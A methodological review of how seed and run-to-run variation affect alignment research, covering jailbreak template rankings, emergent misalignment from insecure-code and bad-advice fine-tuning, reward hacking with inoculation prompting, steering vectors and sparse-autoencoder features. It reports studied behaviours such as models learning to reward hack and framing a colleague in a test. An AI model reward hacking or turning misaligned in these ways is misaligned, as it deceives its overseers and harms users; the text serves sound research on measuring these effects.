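Which prompts jailbreak a model depends mainly on its pretraining run. Researchers often rank jailbreaks on one model, and the ranking may not hold for another. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

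For the overall compliance rate, by contrast, pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, from 11% to 37% for the safety-training seed. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's rate typically lies 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining data. Splitting the corresponding variance in the ratio 32:19 gives standard deviations of roughly 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds. The 2.1-point figure is a σ_run in the usual sense and is fairly close to the estimate for Fraser and colleagues' most variable condition.

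Those few points can reverse comparisons, because the averages for the 25 data collections also have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the full set's 23% of the time. With three pretraining runs per collection, the typical error falls from 3.4 points to 2.0.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, but on different hardware and software. After safety training, models from these three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore made the models only slightly more alike. The two repeats, which used the same hardware and software as each other, had a only slightly higher correlation of 0.851, so the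 rounding differences described earlier seem to be enough to produce a model with different weaknesses.

The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code can also depend on the starting model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model, on the same insecure code. They measured how much this changed the probability that the model assigned to misaligned answers, averaged over four seeds. Fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly over the pretraining run.

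Similar swings appeared in tests without fine-tuning. In one, the model saw sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest training data determine which one wins. For the fine-tuning result, they offer a related conjecture that the model's internal representations break and recover.

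Chance variation between fine-tuning runs could produce some of the sign changes if the true effect of the insecure code is close to zero at many checkpoints, since an average of four runs still has a standard error of half σ_run. The measure is also a change in probability rather than a rate of misaligned answers. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the 12 open models above. Each is one checkpoint from one pretraining run, and more fine-tuning seeds would not show whether a neighboring checkpoint would have resisted the insecure code.

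### Datasets that misalign almost every model

Insecure code has a weak effect on most open models, and σ_run can hide weak effects. In 2025, Turner and colleagues looked for a stronger effect by replacing the code with three datasets of bad advice in plain English, one each on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and every model became misaligned on every dataset. The largest Qwen model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 6% for a coding version of the same model trained on insecure code.

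These are different conditions, not repeated runs of one, so they can't be used to estimate σ_run. But chance differences between runs could not plausibly raise misalignment in every combination of nine models and three datasets. Other groups have found the same effect. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, including those that insecure code had left unchanged. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, based on 1,344 answers each.

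One model per dataset is enough here to conclude that such training causes misalignment, but not that financial data are worse than medical data. Those two models differ by 7.7 points. If σ_run is 3 points, that difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. They were looking for a run that learned the financial data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned, and they found no meaningful case. The largest alignment advantage shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, which suggests that much of it was sampling error. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, but misalignment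 followed the training loss even when the schedule changed, which disturbs training more than a change of seed usually does.

The effect may be strong partly because the training data resemble the test questions. Bad health advice is more like bad advice about money or marriage than insecure code is, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that reckless medical advice directly overlaps with their questions about harm and safety. The effect is repeatable but less surprising than misalignment from training on insecure code.

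A result can also depend on details of the data unrelated to its meaning. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data while keeping its meaning the same, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Repeated runs on a single data file can't reveal this kind of dependence.

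### The dispute over inoculation prompting

Variation between runs may explain an apparent contradiction between two results on inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this technique prevents the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to hack rewards. A team at the UK AI Security Institute published an open reproduction in March 2026. According to Jose and Stastny, the reproduction found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

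*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reproduced Anthropic's experiment with one training run for each of six system prompts. One prompt asked the model to hack, one said hacking was okay, one was neutral, one told the model not to hack, one said hacking was misaligned, and one had no addition. The model, Olmo-7B, learned to hack under all six. On two of the tests, runs with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result.

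This is weak evidence against inoculation. If the prompts made no difference, one of the two that invite or permit hacking would still have the highest score on a given test in a third of such experiments. There was also little misalignment to prevent on three of the four tests. In a comparable run without inoculation, Olmo-7B was misaligned in 2% to 3.5% of cases on those three, and in 18% on the fourth, in which the model can frame a colleague for a violation.

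Runs differed a great deal on that test. Golechha and colleagues used two seeds per model in other experiments, where the model first learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. Two Olmo-7B runs framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. When the prompts also described the hacks, the rates were 44% and 71%. Two runs of the larger Olmo-32B gave 25% and 15%. These pairs suggest a σ_run of 7 to 19 points, though it may be smaller where the average rate is lower.

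Suppose that σ_run was 8 points in the inoculation experiment, that each rate came from 100 conversations, and that inoculation really removed all of the 18%. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 12 points, and a test that accounted for σ_run would detect the effect only about a third of the time. Run-to-run variation of that size could explain the missing benefit, but nobody has repeated those six runs, so it has not been shown to be the cause.

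The settings also differ in ways that could affect the results. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an Anthropic model in the company's coding environments, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the misalignment they found as strong and consistent across all their tests. Golechha and colleagues used a small open model and programming contest problems. Their inoculation runs also penalized the model for moving far from its original behavior, and they later found that more misalignment could be expected without this penalty. A reply to a reader's question below the post agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

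Jose and Stastny provide better evidence, with five runs per condition. Their inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack, while hacking models without inoculation scored higher. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than Olmo-7B, and included two of the same tests. Their result supports MacDiarmid and colleagues, at least for that model in one environment. Their permutation tests cover the document-trained models but not the direct comparison between hacking models with and without inoculation. Several new runs of Olmo-7B without the penalty, half of them inoculated, would show whether the disagreement comes from the model or from chance.

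### All-or-none outcomes

An outcome is *all-or-none* if a behavior appears in some runs of a condition and is absent, or nearly absent, from the others. Learning to reward hack can be all-or-none, and so can failure in the BERT runs. The Greek reasoning model's one low run might be another example, but three runs are too few to tell.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) gives an example from models that click through web pages. On the hardest task, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The mean of such a mixture is about 0.52 and its standard deviation about 0.35, so a report of "0.52 ± 0.35" would suggest a typical run that never occurred. (The split rests on ten runs. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, while a comparison of statistical models clearly favored two groups.)

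When some runs show a behavior and others don't show it at all, it is more informative to report the share of runs that show it and, separately, how strongly those runs show it. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) does this for a program that learns to solve equations. Six of eight runs with one training recipe succeeded, with an average score of 0.83 and a range from 0.69 to 0.91. The other two stalled, solving the easiest type of equation in training but falling into short loops of repeated actions on new problems.

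Single runs can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied tasks on which models of the same size succeed or fail depending on the seed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with model size, but a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the more common outcome, which switches from failure to success when the share passes one half. The same could happen in a misalignment experiment. If adding bad examples raises the share of misaligned runs from 40% to 60%, a team with one run per condition may well see an aligned model and then a misaligned one, and conclude that misalignment starts at a threshold amount of bad data.

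The share of runs that show a behavior is uncertain, and the exact binomial interval gives a range for it. If the true share across all possible runs is p, the probability that all n independent runs show the behavior is pⁿ. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so when every run shows the behavior, the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025. For three runs, this is the cube root of 0.025, or 0.29. When only some runs show the behavior, the lower limit is the value of p that gives a 2.5% probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, and the upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% probability of a count at least as low.

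| Runs that show the behavior | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 6 of 8 | 35% to 97% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

Three misaligned models out of three are thus consistent with a recipe that leaves most models aligned, and five aligned models out of five are consistent with a recipe that misaligns half of them. To compute the interval, a team needs a clear rule for what counts as showing the behavior, and it should set that rule before looking at the results. The interval also assumes that only the seed varies, so it applies only to new runs of the same recipe from the same starting model.

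Rare outcomes take many runs to find. If a behavior appears in 10% of runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three runs and 59% for five. A team would have to train 29 models for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

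## Variation in steering vectors and internal features

Some alignment experiments change a model's behavior without changing its weights, so there may be no training run to repeat. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Steering results can still vary because the vector depends on the prompts that researchers used to make it.

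### How researchers make a steering vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common method called contrastive activation addition. They started with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a certain behavior and the other doesn't. For each question, they appended each answer in turn, recorded the activations at the answer token in one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The steering vector is the average of these differences d over n questions:

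steering vector = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

To steer the model, they multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations in the same layer while the model answered new questions.

Once the team has chosen its questions, this calculation has no random step, so repeating it with the same questions gives the same vector, apart from rounding. To learn how much the vector depends on the questions, the team has to draw new sets of questions and recompute the vector for each.

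Other methods add more variation. Some find a vector by optimization from a random starting point, so each optimization is a small training run with its own seed. *Topological Steering* (2026) describes a method that makes random choices while constructing the vector, and reports five runs in which only the seed changed. Researchers can also take a vector from a fine-tuned model, such as one trained on bad advice. Testing new prompts then shows only how precisely they have measured that one model, so σ_run matters again. If the steered model samples its answers, the measured effect also varies slightly each time.

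### How well two draws agree

Let v be the average difference over all the prompt pairs a team could have drawn, and let T be the total variance of a single pair's difference, which is its average squared distance from v. Averaging n independent pairs divides this variance by n, so the resulting vector has an expected squared length of |v|² + T/n.

Now suppose two teams draw n pairs each. Their vectors are v + e₁ and v + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the averaged deviations. The dot product of the two vectors is

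|v|² + v·e₁ + v·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The last three terms average zero because the draws are independent. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is the dot product divided by the two lengths. This gives

expected cosine ≈ |v|²/(|v|² + T/n)

If T is 50 times |v|², two vectors computed from 50 pairs each have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other. Reaching 0.9 takes 450 pairs per vector, and reaching 0.95 takes 950. Each vector is closer to v than to the other team's vector, because v itself has no noise. Its cosine with v is the square root of its cosine with the other team's vector, or about 0.71 with 50 pairs and 0.95 with 450.

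The approximation works best when the deviations are spread over many dimensions. If a few dimensions dominate, such as those that distinguish the answer token "A" from "B", some pairs of draws will agree much better than others.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) measured how quickly steering vectors stabilize as more pairs are used, with Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets about behavior and personality. Braun compared vectors from random subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But the reference included the pairs in each subset, which raises the agreement. By the same reasoning as above, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to only about 0.76 between two separate draws of 100, and 0.95 at 150 pairs to about 0.86 between two separate draws of 150.

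*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 pairs vary too much to show any difference between types of prompt. With 200 to 500 pairs, the cosine between vectors from different draws was above 0.99. But each dataset has only 1,000 questions, so large draws share many of them, and here too the cosine would probably be lower for independent draws.

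Some prompts gave stable vectors from only a few pairs. When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behavior before each question and recorded activations before the model answered, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. But every pair for a given behavior used the same two instructions, so every difference in activations contained the same contrast. The result shows that new questions barely change the vector, but a differently worded instruction might change it much more. Across seven types of prompt, vectors for the same behavior had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86.

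The ratio of |v|² to T also helps predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) calculated a similar ratio, dividing the squared length of the vector by the summed variances of the positive and negative activations. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with the strength of the steering effect. This may be partly because a longer vector pushes the model further at the same multiplier. But in artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the vector recovered that direction, as the formula predicts.

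### Stable directions with unstable effects

A steering vector's effect on a given input can be unpredictable even when the vector's direction is known precisely. Tan and colleagues tested two models on 40 datasets, making each vector from 40% of a dataset, typically 400 pairs. For every behavior, the effect of a single vector varied widely between inputs. In several datasets, steering made the target answer less likely for almost half of the inputs.

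The format of the questions caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", yet some vectors worked much better when the target answer was one particular letter. Using more pairs would make such a vector more stable but would not remove this bias.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The share was between 29% and 43% for each of the seven prompt types they compared, including those whose vectors had settled after 10 pairs. The prompt types worked well on largely the same datasets, but their effects on individual inputs were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore work on different inputs.

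Different directions can have the same average effect because part of a vector may have no effect on the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) set this out mathematically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activations. If Ju = 0 for some direction u, then v and v + u have the same effect, so a team can't tell from behavior alone which of them it has found.

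Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the argument. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts received similar scores for traits such as politeness and sentiment. Some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, so the scores may have been similar because neither vector changed the text much. In another test, they added random perpendicular vectors of length one, which may be too short to matter next to the steering vector.

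Studies that redraw examples or resample answers generally find modest variation in the average effect. Ha, Lee and colleagues (*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward three kinds of empathic reply, using 100 high-empathy and 100 low-empathy examples for each vector. They measured two sources of variation separately. The table shows the increase in each trait, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over 200 test posts. The first value in both columns comes from the same run.

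| Trait | New draws of examples | Same vector and posts, new sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging feelings | 0.080, 0.100, 0.105 | 0.080, 0.075, 0.025 |
| Showing understanding | 0.32, 0.43, 0.48 | 0.32, 0.41, 0.32 |
| Asking about the situation | 0.57, 0.56, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.45, 0.42 |

Every vector raised its trait every time. Sampling new answers changed the size of the effect about as much as drawing new examples did, so a team that had tried only new examples could have mistaken variation in the sampled answers for variation in the vector. The comparison is rough because each column has only three seeds.

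*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds its steering vector from a circuit, a set of connected features inside the model, and reports results from two draws of contrasting examples. The vectors from the two draws had average cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and they affected behavior similarly. The circuits, which are used to explain how the steering works, were less repeatable. The two draws shared 77% of all connections found in either one for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy.

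A small spread across test seeds is weaker evidence of reliability than a small spread across vectors made from different prompts. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which uses ready-made persona vectors to reduce sycophancy, tests a "skeptic" vector on two models and reports standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.058 across three test seeds. These figures measure how repeatable the test is, and vectors made from new prompts could vary more.

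### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers also look for *features*, directions in a model's activations that seem to correspond to recognizable concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns many features and reconstructs each activation from a small number of them. The language model stays frozen, but the SAE has to be trained, so it has a seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the SAEs' starting weights. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of features. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its match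 was at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back into the activations.

The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the model has none.

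Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and SAE sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder weights. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it leveled off at about 8%.

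Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Different seeds seem to produce different directions for describing the same space, just as a plane can be described with many pairs of axes. A team should therefore be careful about treating a single unstable feature as a basic unit of the model's computation.

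Both studies also found that SAEs which penalize the total activity of features give more repeatable results than those which keep a fixed number of the most active ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, under 1% of features were unstable with the penalty, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports partly repeatable results for a method that learns a set of concept vectors. With a new seed, themes such as hacking, explosives and trafficking returned, but the number of vectors and how finely they divided each theme changed.

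Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because two runs may change different features. Researchers studying emergent misalignment fine-tuned Llama and Qwen once each, identified the features that changed most, and reported ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. As a preliminary check, they later fine-tuned each model with three seeds. Of the 200 features that changed most in each run, 145 were common to all three Llama runs and 158 to all three Qwen runs. All ten features reported for Llama appeared in all three of its runs. For Qwen, only five of the ten did, and nine appeared in at least two.

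The cutoff of 200 makes the Qwen result look less stable than it probably is, since a tiny change can move a feature from rank 195 to rank 205. The researchers found 93% to 100% of one run's top 100 features among the top 200 of another run. However, matching features across runs requires using the same SAE, so the check doesn't show whether a new SAE would contain them. Some of the overlap may also come from changes that any fine-tuning on similar text would cause. Bad advice misaligns almost every model, so features linked to a less reliable effect, such as that of insecure code, could vary more.

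### What counts as an independent repetition

The variance formula for training runs also applies to steering if each independently made vector is treated as one run. What a team has to repeat depends on how it obtained the vector or feature.

| Type of study | An independent repetition | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, frozen model | A vector from a separate draw of prompt pairs | New answers with the same vector |
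| Mean-difference vector based on one pair of instructions | A vector from newly written instructions | New questions with the same instructions |
| Optimized vector | A new optimization with a new starting point and new training prompts | New test prompts |
| Vector from a fine-tuned model | A new fine-tuning run, followed by a new vector | New prompts for the same fine-tuned model |
| SAE features of a frozen model | A new SAE with a new seed | New text for the same SAE |
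| Features changed by fine-tuning | A new fine-tuning run; a new SAE as well if the claim is about individual features | New prompts for the same two models |

Separate draws should not share prompts. A team with 500 pairs that wants to compare vectors built from 250 pairs each can split the set in half, but this gives only one independent comparison, because repeated random splits reuse the same 500 pairs.

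Even separate draws of examples share any bias in the collection they come from. Ha and colleagues found that steering Llama to ask more questions also made it acknowledge feelings less, by 0.12 points. When they balanced the examples so that high- and low-scoring replies did not differ on the other traits, the drop shrank to 0.05 points. New draws from the unbalanced collection would have reproduced the larger drop.

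## What one run can show, and how choosing among runs distorts it

The hypothetical team trained one model on insecure code and found 20% misaligned answers, compared with 2% before training. It might conclude any of the following:

- Training on this code can make the model misaligned.
- Training on this code usually makes the model misaligned.
- Training on this code makes about 20% of the model's answers misaligned.
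- Training on this code causes more misalignment than training on some other data.

If the trained model had also scored 2%, the team might have concluded that the training has no such effect. One sound run is enough to show that misalignment can arise, but it is weak evidence for the other four claims.

### Showing that a behavior can arise

A single example proves that something is possible. If the judge is reliable, the team's result shows that this recipe can produce a misaligned model.

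It is harder to show that the insecure code caused the change. The baseline in a before-and-after comparison is the original model, a single set of weights with no run-to-run variance, which the team can measure as precisely as it likes. But the comparison doesn't show what training on harmless data would have done. Fraser and colleagues found that harmless instruction data made models more harmful in every case. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less, so the new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. In a more targeted version, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewords harmless requests so that the model at first refuses them, pairs them with ordinary harmless answers, and studies when the model's new willingness to comply carries over to harmful requests.

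To attribute the result to the insecure code, the team therefore needs a control run on secure code, which is also subject to chance. If σ_run is 5 points in both conditions, the standard error is 5 points for the before-and-after difference and 7.1 points for the difference from the control. If the control scored 5%, the 15-point gap would still be 2.1 standard errors.

Even with a fixed baseline, the direction of a change can depend on the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three runs of a method that trains a model on the majority vote among its own answers, all tested on the same 175 problems. In one run the model learned 20 problems and lost 11 that it had solved before, which a team with only that run would have reported as an improvement. In the other two runs the model lost more problems than it learned, with 19 learned and 29 lost in one, and 18 learned and 24 lost in the other.

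### How often and how strongly it arises

One positive run out of one is compatible with a true share of positive runs anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If every share seemed equally likely beforehand, one positive run raises the probability that most runs are positive from 50% to 75%. A strong effect in that run doesn't make the share any more certain. A model that gives misaligned answers 90% of the time could still come from a recipe that produces no misalignment in nine runs out of ten. Comparing the shares for two recipes is harder still. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares networks with and without memory in a grid world, gives 93 as the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire a behavior.

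A single run also gives a poor estimate of the rate. If the team knew that σ_run was 5 points, its 20% result would have a 95% interval from about 10% to 30%. But the team can't estimate σ_run from one run.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single-seed result can be typical or extreme. As a control, the study disabled randomly selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in three language models, using one seed for the selection, and later repeated this with eight more seeds. For OLMo 1B, the original value was the median, and all the values lay within about one point. For Pythia 1B, the original value was 36%, the highest of the nine, and the other eight averaged 8%. These seeds determined which heads were disabled, not how the models were trained, but a single training run can mislead in the same way.

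### Which condition produces more

Suppose condition A really produces 3 points more misalignment than condition B and σ_run is 5 points. With one run of each, B will show more misalignment than A about a third of the time. If the true difference is 10 points, B will still show more 8% of the time.

Small differences are common when researchers compare variants of one method. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven metrics. On nine others, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the variants were equally good, this would happen 38% of the time on any given metric, so scoring best on one of those nine is very little evidence that a variant is better.

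Chanin also gives a threshold for comparing two single scores, using a standard deviation s estimated from five repeats. The scores should differ by more than 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s. Chanin's own values of s come from scoring one fixed SAE five times, so they leave out the variation from training and are too small for comparing recipes. But the formula works for training runs too. The hypothetical team's five runs had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points.

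### Claiming that training has no effect

If one run from each condition gives the same misalignment rate and σ_run is 5 points, the 95% interval for the true difference is −14 to +14 points, so a team could have missed a large effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the models had a significant increase in misalignment with one seed but not the other. A team that used only the other seed could have reported that insecure code did not make those models more misaligned.

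Even several runs can be too few. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines in a noisy environment. The researchers then simulated the test, using the spread among those five seeds and assuming that the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad. In the simulation, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds and 84% of the time with fifteen. The real test with fifteen seeds gave p < 0.002 against every baseline. Running more seeds after a disappointing result can create false positives, but it would rarely produce p-values that low.

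*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an audit of the book's own earlier claims. Verma retracted the claim that storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 does not reduce quality, which rested on one seed. A claim about a much larger effect survived the audit. Instead of reporting "no effect", a team should report the largest effect that its data can't exclude, which for two single runs is usually too large to be reassuring.

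### The case for single runs

A single run is easiest to defend when the effect is very large. In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026), a system that learns to choose experiments and revise theories found the exact answer in 89% to 90.25% of cases on three seeds, and the strongest alternative did so in 78.75% to 80.25%. Any one seed would have given the right order, but the researchers know that ten points is a large gap in their setting because they ran three. The hypothetical team's rise of 18 points is very large compared with the σ_run of about 2 points in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, but unremarkable compared with the 7 to 19 points suggested by Golechha and colleagues' paired runs.

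When the baseline is close to zero, a large effect can be convincing even if σ_run is unknown. Suppose training leaves the average misalignment rate at the original model's 2%. Then at most one run in ten could reach 20%, because that alone would bring the average to 2%, even if every other run scored zero. A single run at 20% therefore gives a p-value of at most 0.10 against the hypothesis of no average change, and a run at 40% gives at most 0.05. The argument weakens quickly if harmless training also raises the rate. If the control runs average 5%, the bound for a run at 20% rises to 0.25.

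Another defense is that the work is exploratory. A team looking for leads learns more from ten conditions tried once than from two tried five times, and a false lead wastes only a follow-up experiment. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, accepts that one result is better than none and compares this with physics, where researchers announce first results quickly and others later confirm or reject them. Picard complains that deep learning skips the confirmation. Exploring with single runs is reasonable if the team says so and repeats the experiments behind any leads it wants others to rely on.

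Cost limits what a team can find out, but being unable to afford more runs doesn't make the evidence stronger. Repeating even one condition once is more useful than it seems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat such a repeat as a control condition because it shows how much results differ when nothing has changed. They compare it to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. Two runs give only a crude estimate of σ_run (the true value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate), but they can show that the noise is as large as the effects under study.

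A single run cannot show how much results vary between seeds, and Verma warns against using the variation between its checkpoints as a substitute. Verma does accept one seed for some measurements, such as how much a technique speeds up text generation, if results are stable across many prompts and settings. That seems right when the claim is about an existing model and not about the training that produced it.

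### New datasets instead of new seeds

The best argument for single runs is that the money is better spent on new datasets or models. Suppose a team wants to know the average effect of bad advice in general, and can afford six runs. Let σ_data be the standard deviation between datasets' own average rates. With six datasets and one run on each, the variance of the overall mean is

(σ_data² + σ_run²)/6

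With one dataset and six seeds, it is

σ_data² + σ_run²/6

If σ_data is 6 points and σ_run is 5, the standard error is 3.2 points for six datasets with one run each and 6.3 points for six seeds on one dataset. New datasets are the better choice for this claim whatever the values are, because they average out both kinds of variation. The team doesn't need to know σ_run, since the spread among the six results already includes it. Turner and colleagues found misalignment in every combination of nine models and three datasets, which is why their result is convincing without repeated seeds.

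Running many conditions once each can support claims about the average or the general direction across conditions, but not claims about any one condition. Suppose a team trains one model on each of ten datasets. Nine of the datasets misalign every model trained on them, and the tenth misaligns half. Half the time, the team will see ten successes and report that all ten datasets reliably cause misalignment. Otherwise, it will see one failure and may start looking for what makes that dataset safe. Both conclusions are wrong, and the team would need more runs on the tenth dataset to find out why.

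New conditions also have to differ in the ways the claim covers. For example, ten datasets written by the same model with the same instructions may share a flaw.

### Rerunning until an effect appears

If training has no effect and each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, a team has a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. Few researchers would deliberately repeat an experiment until it gave a positive result. But when a run shows no effect, they naturally suspect a bug, change a setting and try again. They seldom give the same scrutiny to a run that shows the expected effect.

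Reporting only the successful run does little harm to the claim that a behavior can arise, since a model that clearly becomes misaligned on the tenth attempt is still misaligned. But it distorts every claim about how often the behavior arises, because readers see one success in one attempt when the team saw one in ten. Reporting the failed attempts too fixes most of the problem and requires no new runs.

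### The best of several runs

Keeping the best run exaggerates an effect by a predictable amount. Write the score of run i as μ + σ_run·Z_i, where Z_i follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Let φ(z) be the height of this curve at z and Φ(z) the probability that one draw falls below z. The highest of n independent draws is below z only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, n·φ(z)·Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, so its mean is

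E_n = ∫ z·n·φ(z)·Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

For two runs this equals 1/√π, or 0.56. The other values come from numerical integration.

| Runs tried | Average height of the best run above the mean, in units of σ_run | In points, if σ_run is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Most of the exaggeration comes from the first few runs. A team doesn't need to search hundreds of seeds to mislead itself.

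Measurements fit this curve closely. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 1,965 datasets and compared the best seed's AUC with the average. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The best of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 seeds exceeded the average by 0.012, 0.016, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.026, respectively. Dividing each gain by its E_n gives between 0.010 and 0.011, as the formula predicts for a constant standard deviation. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

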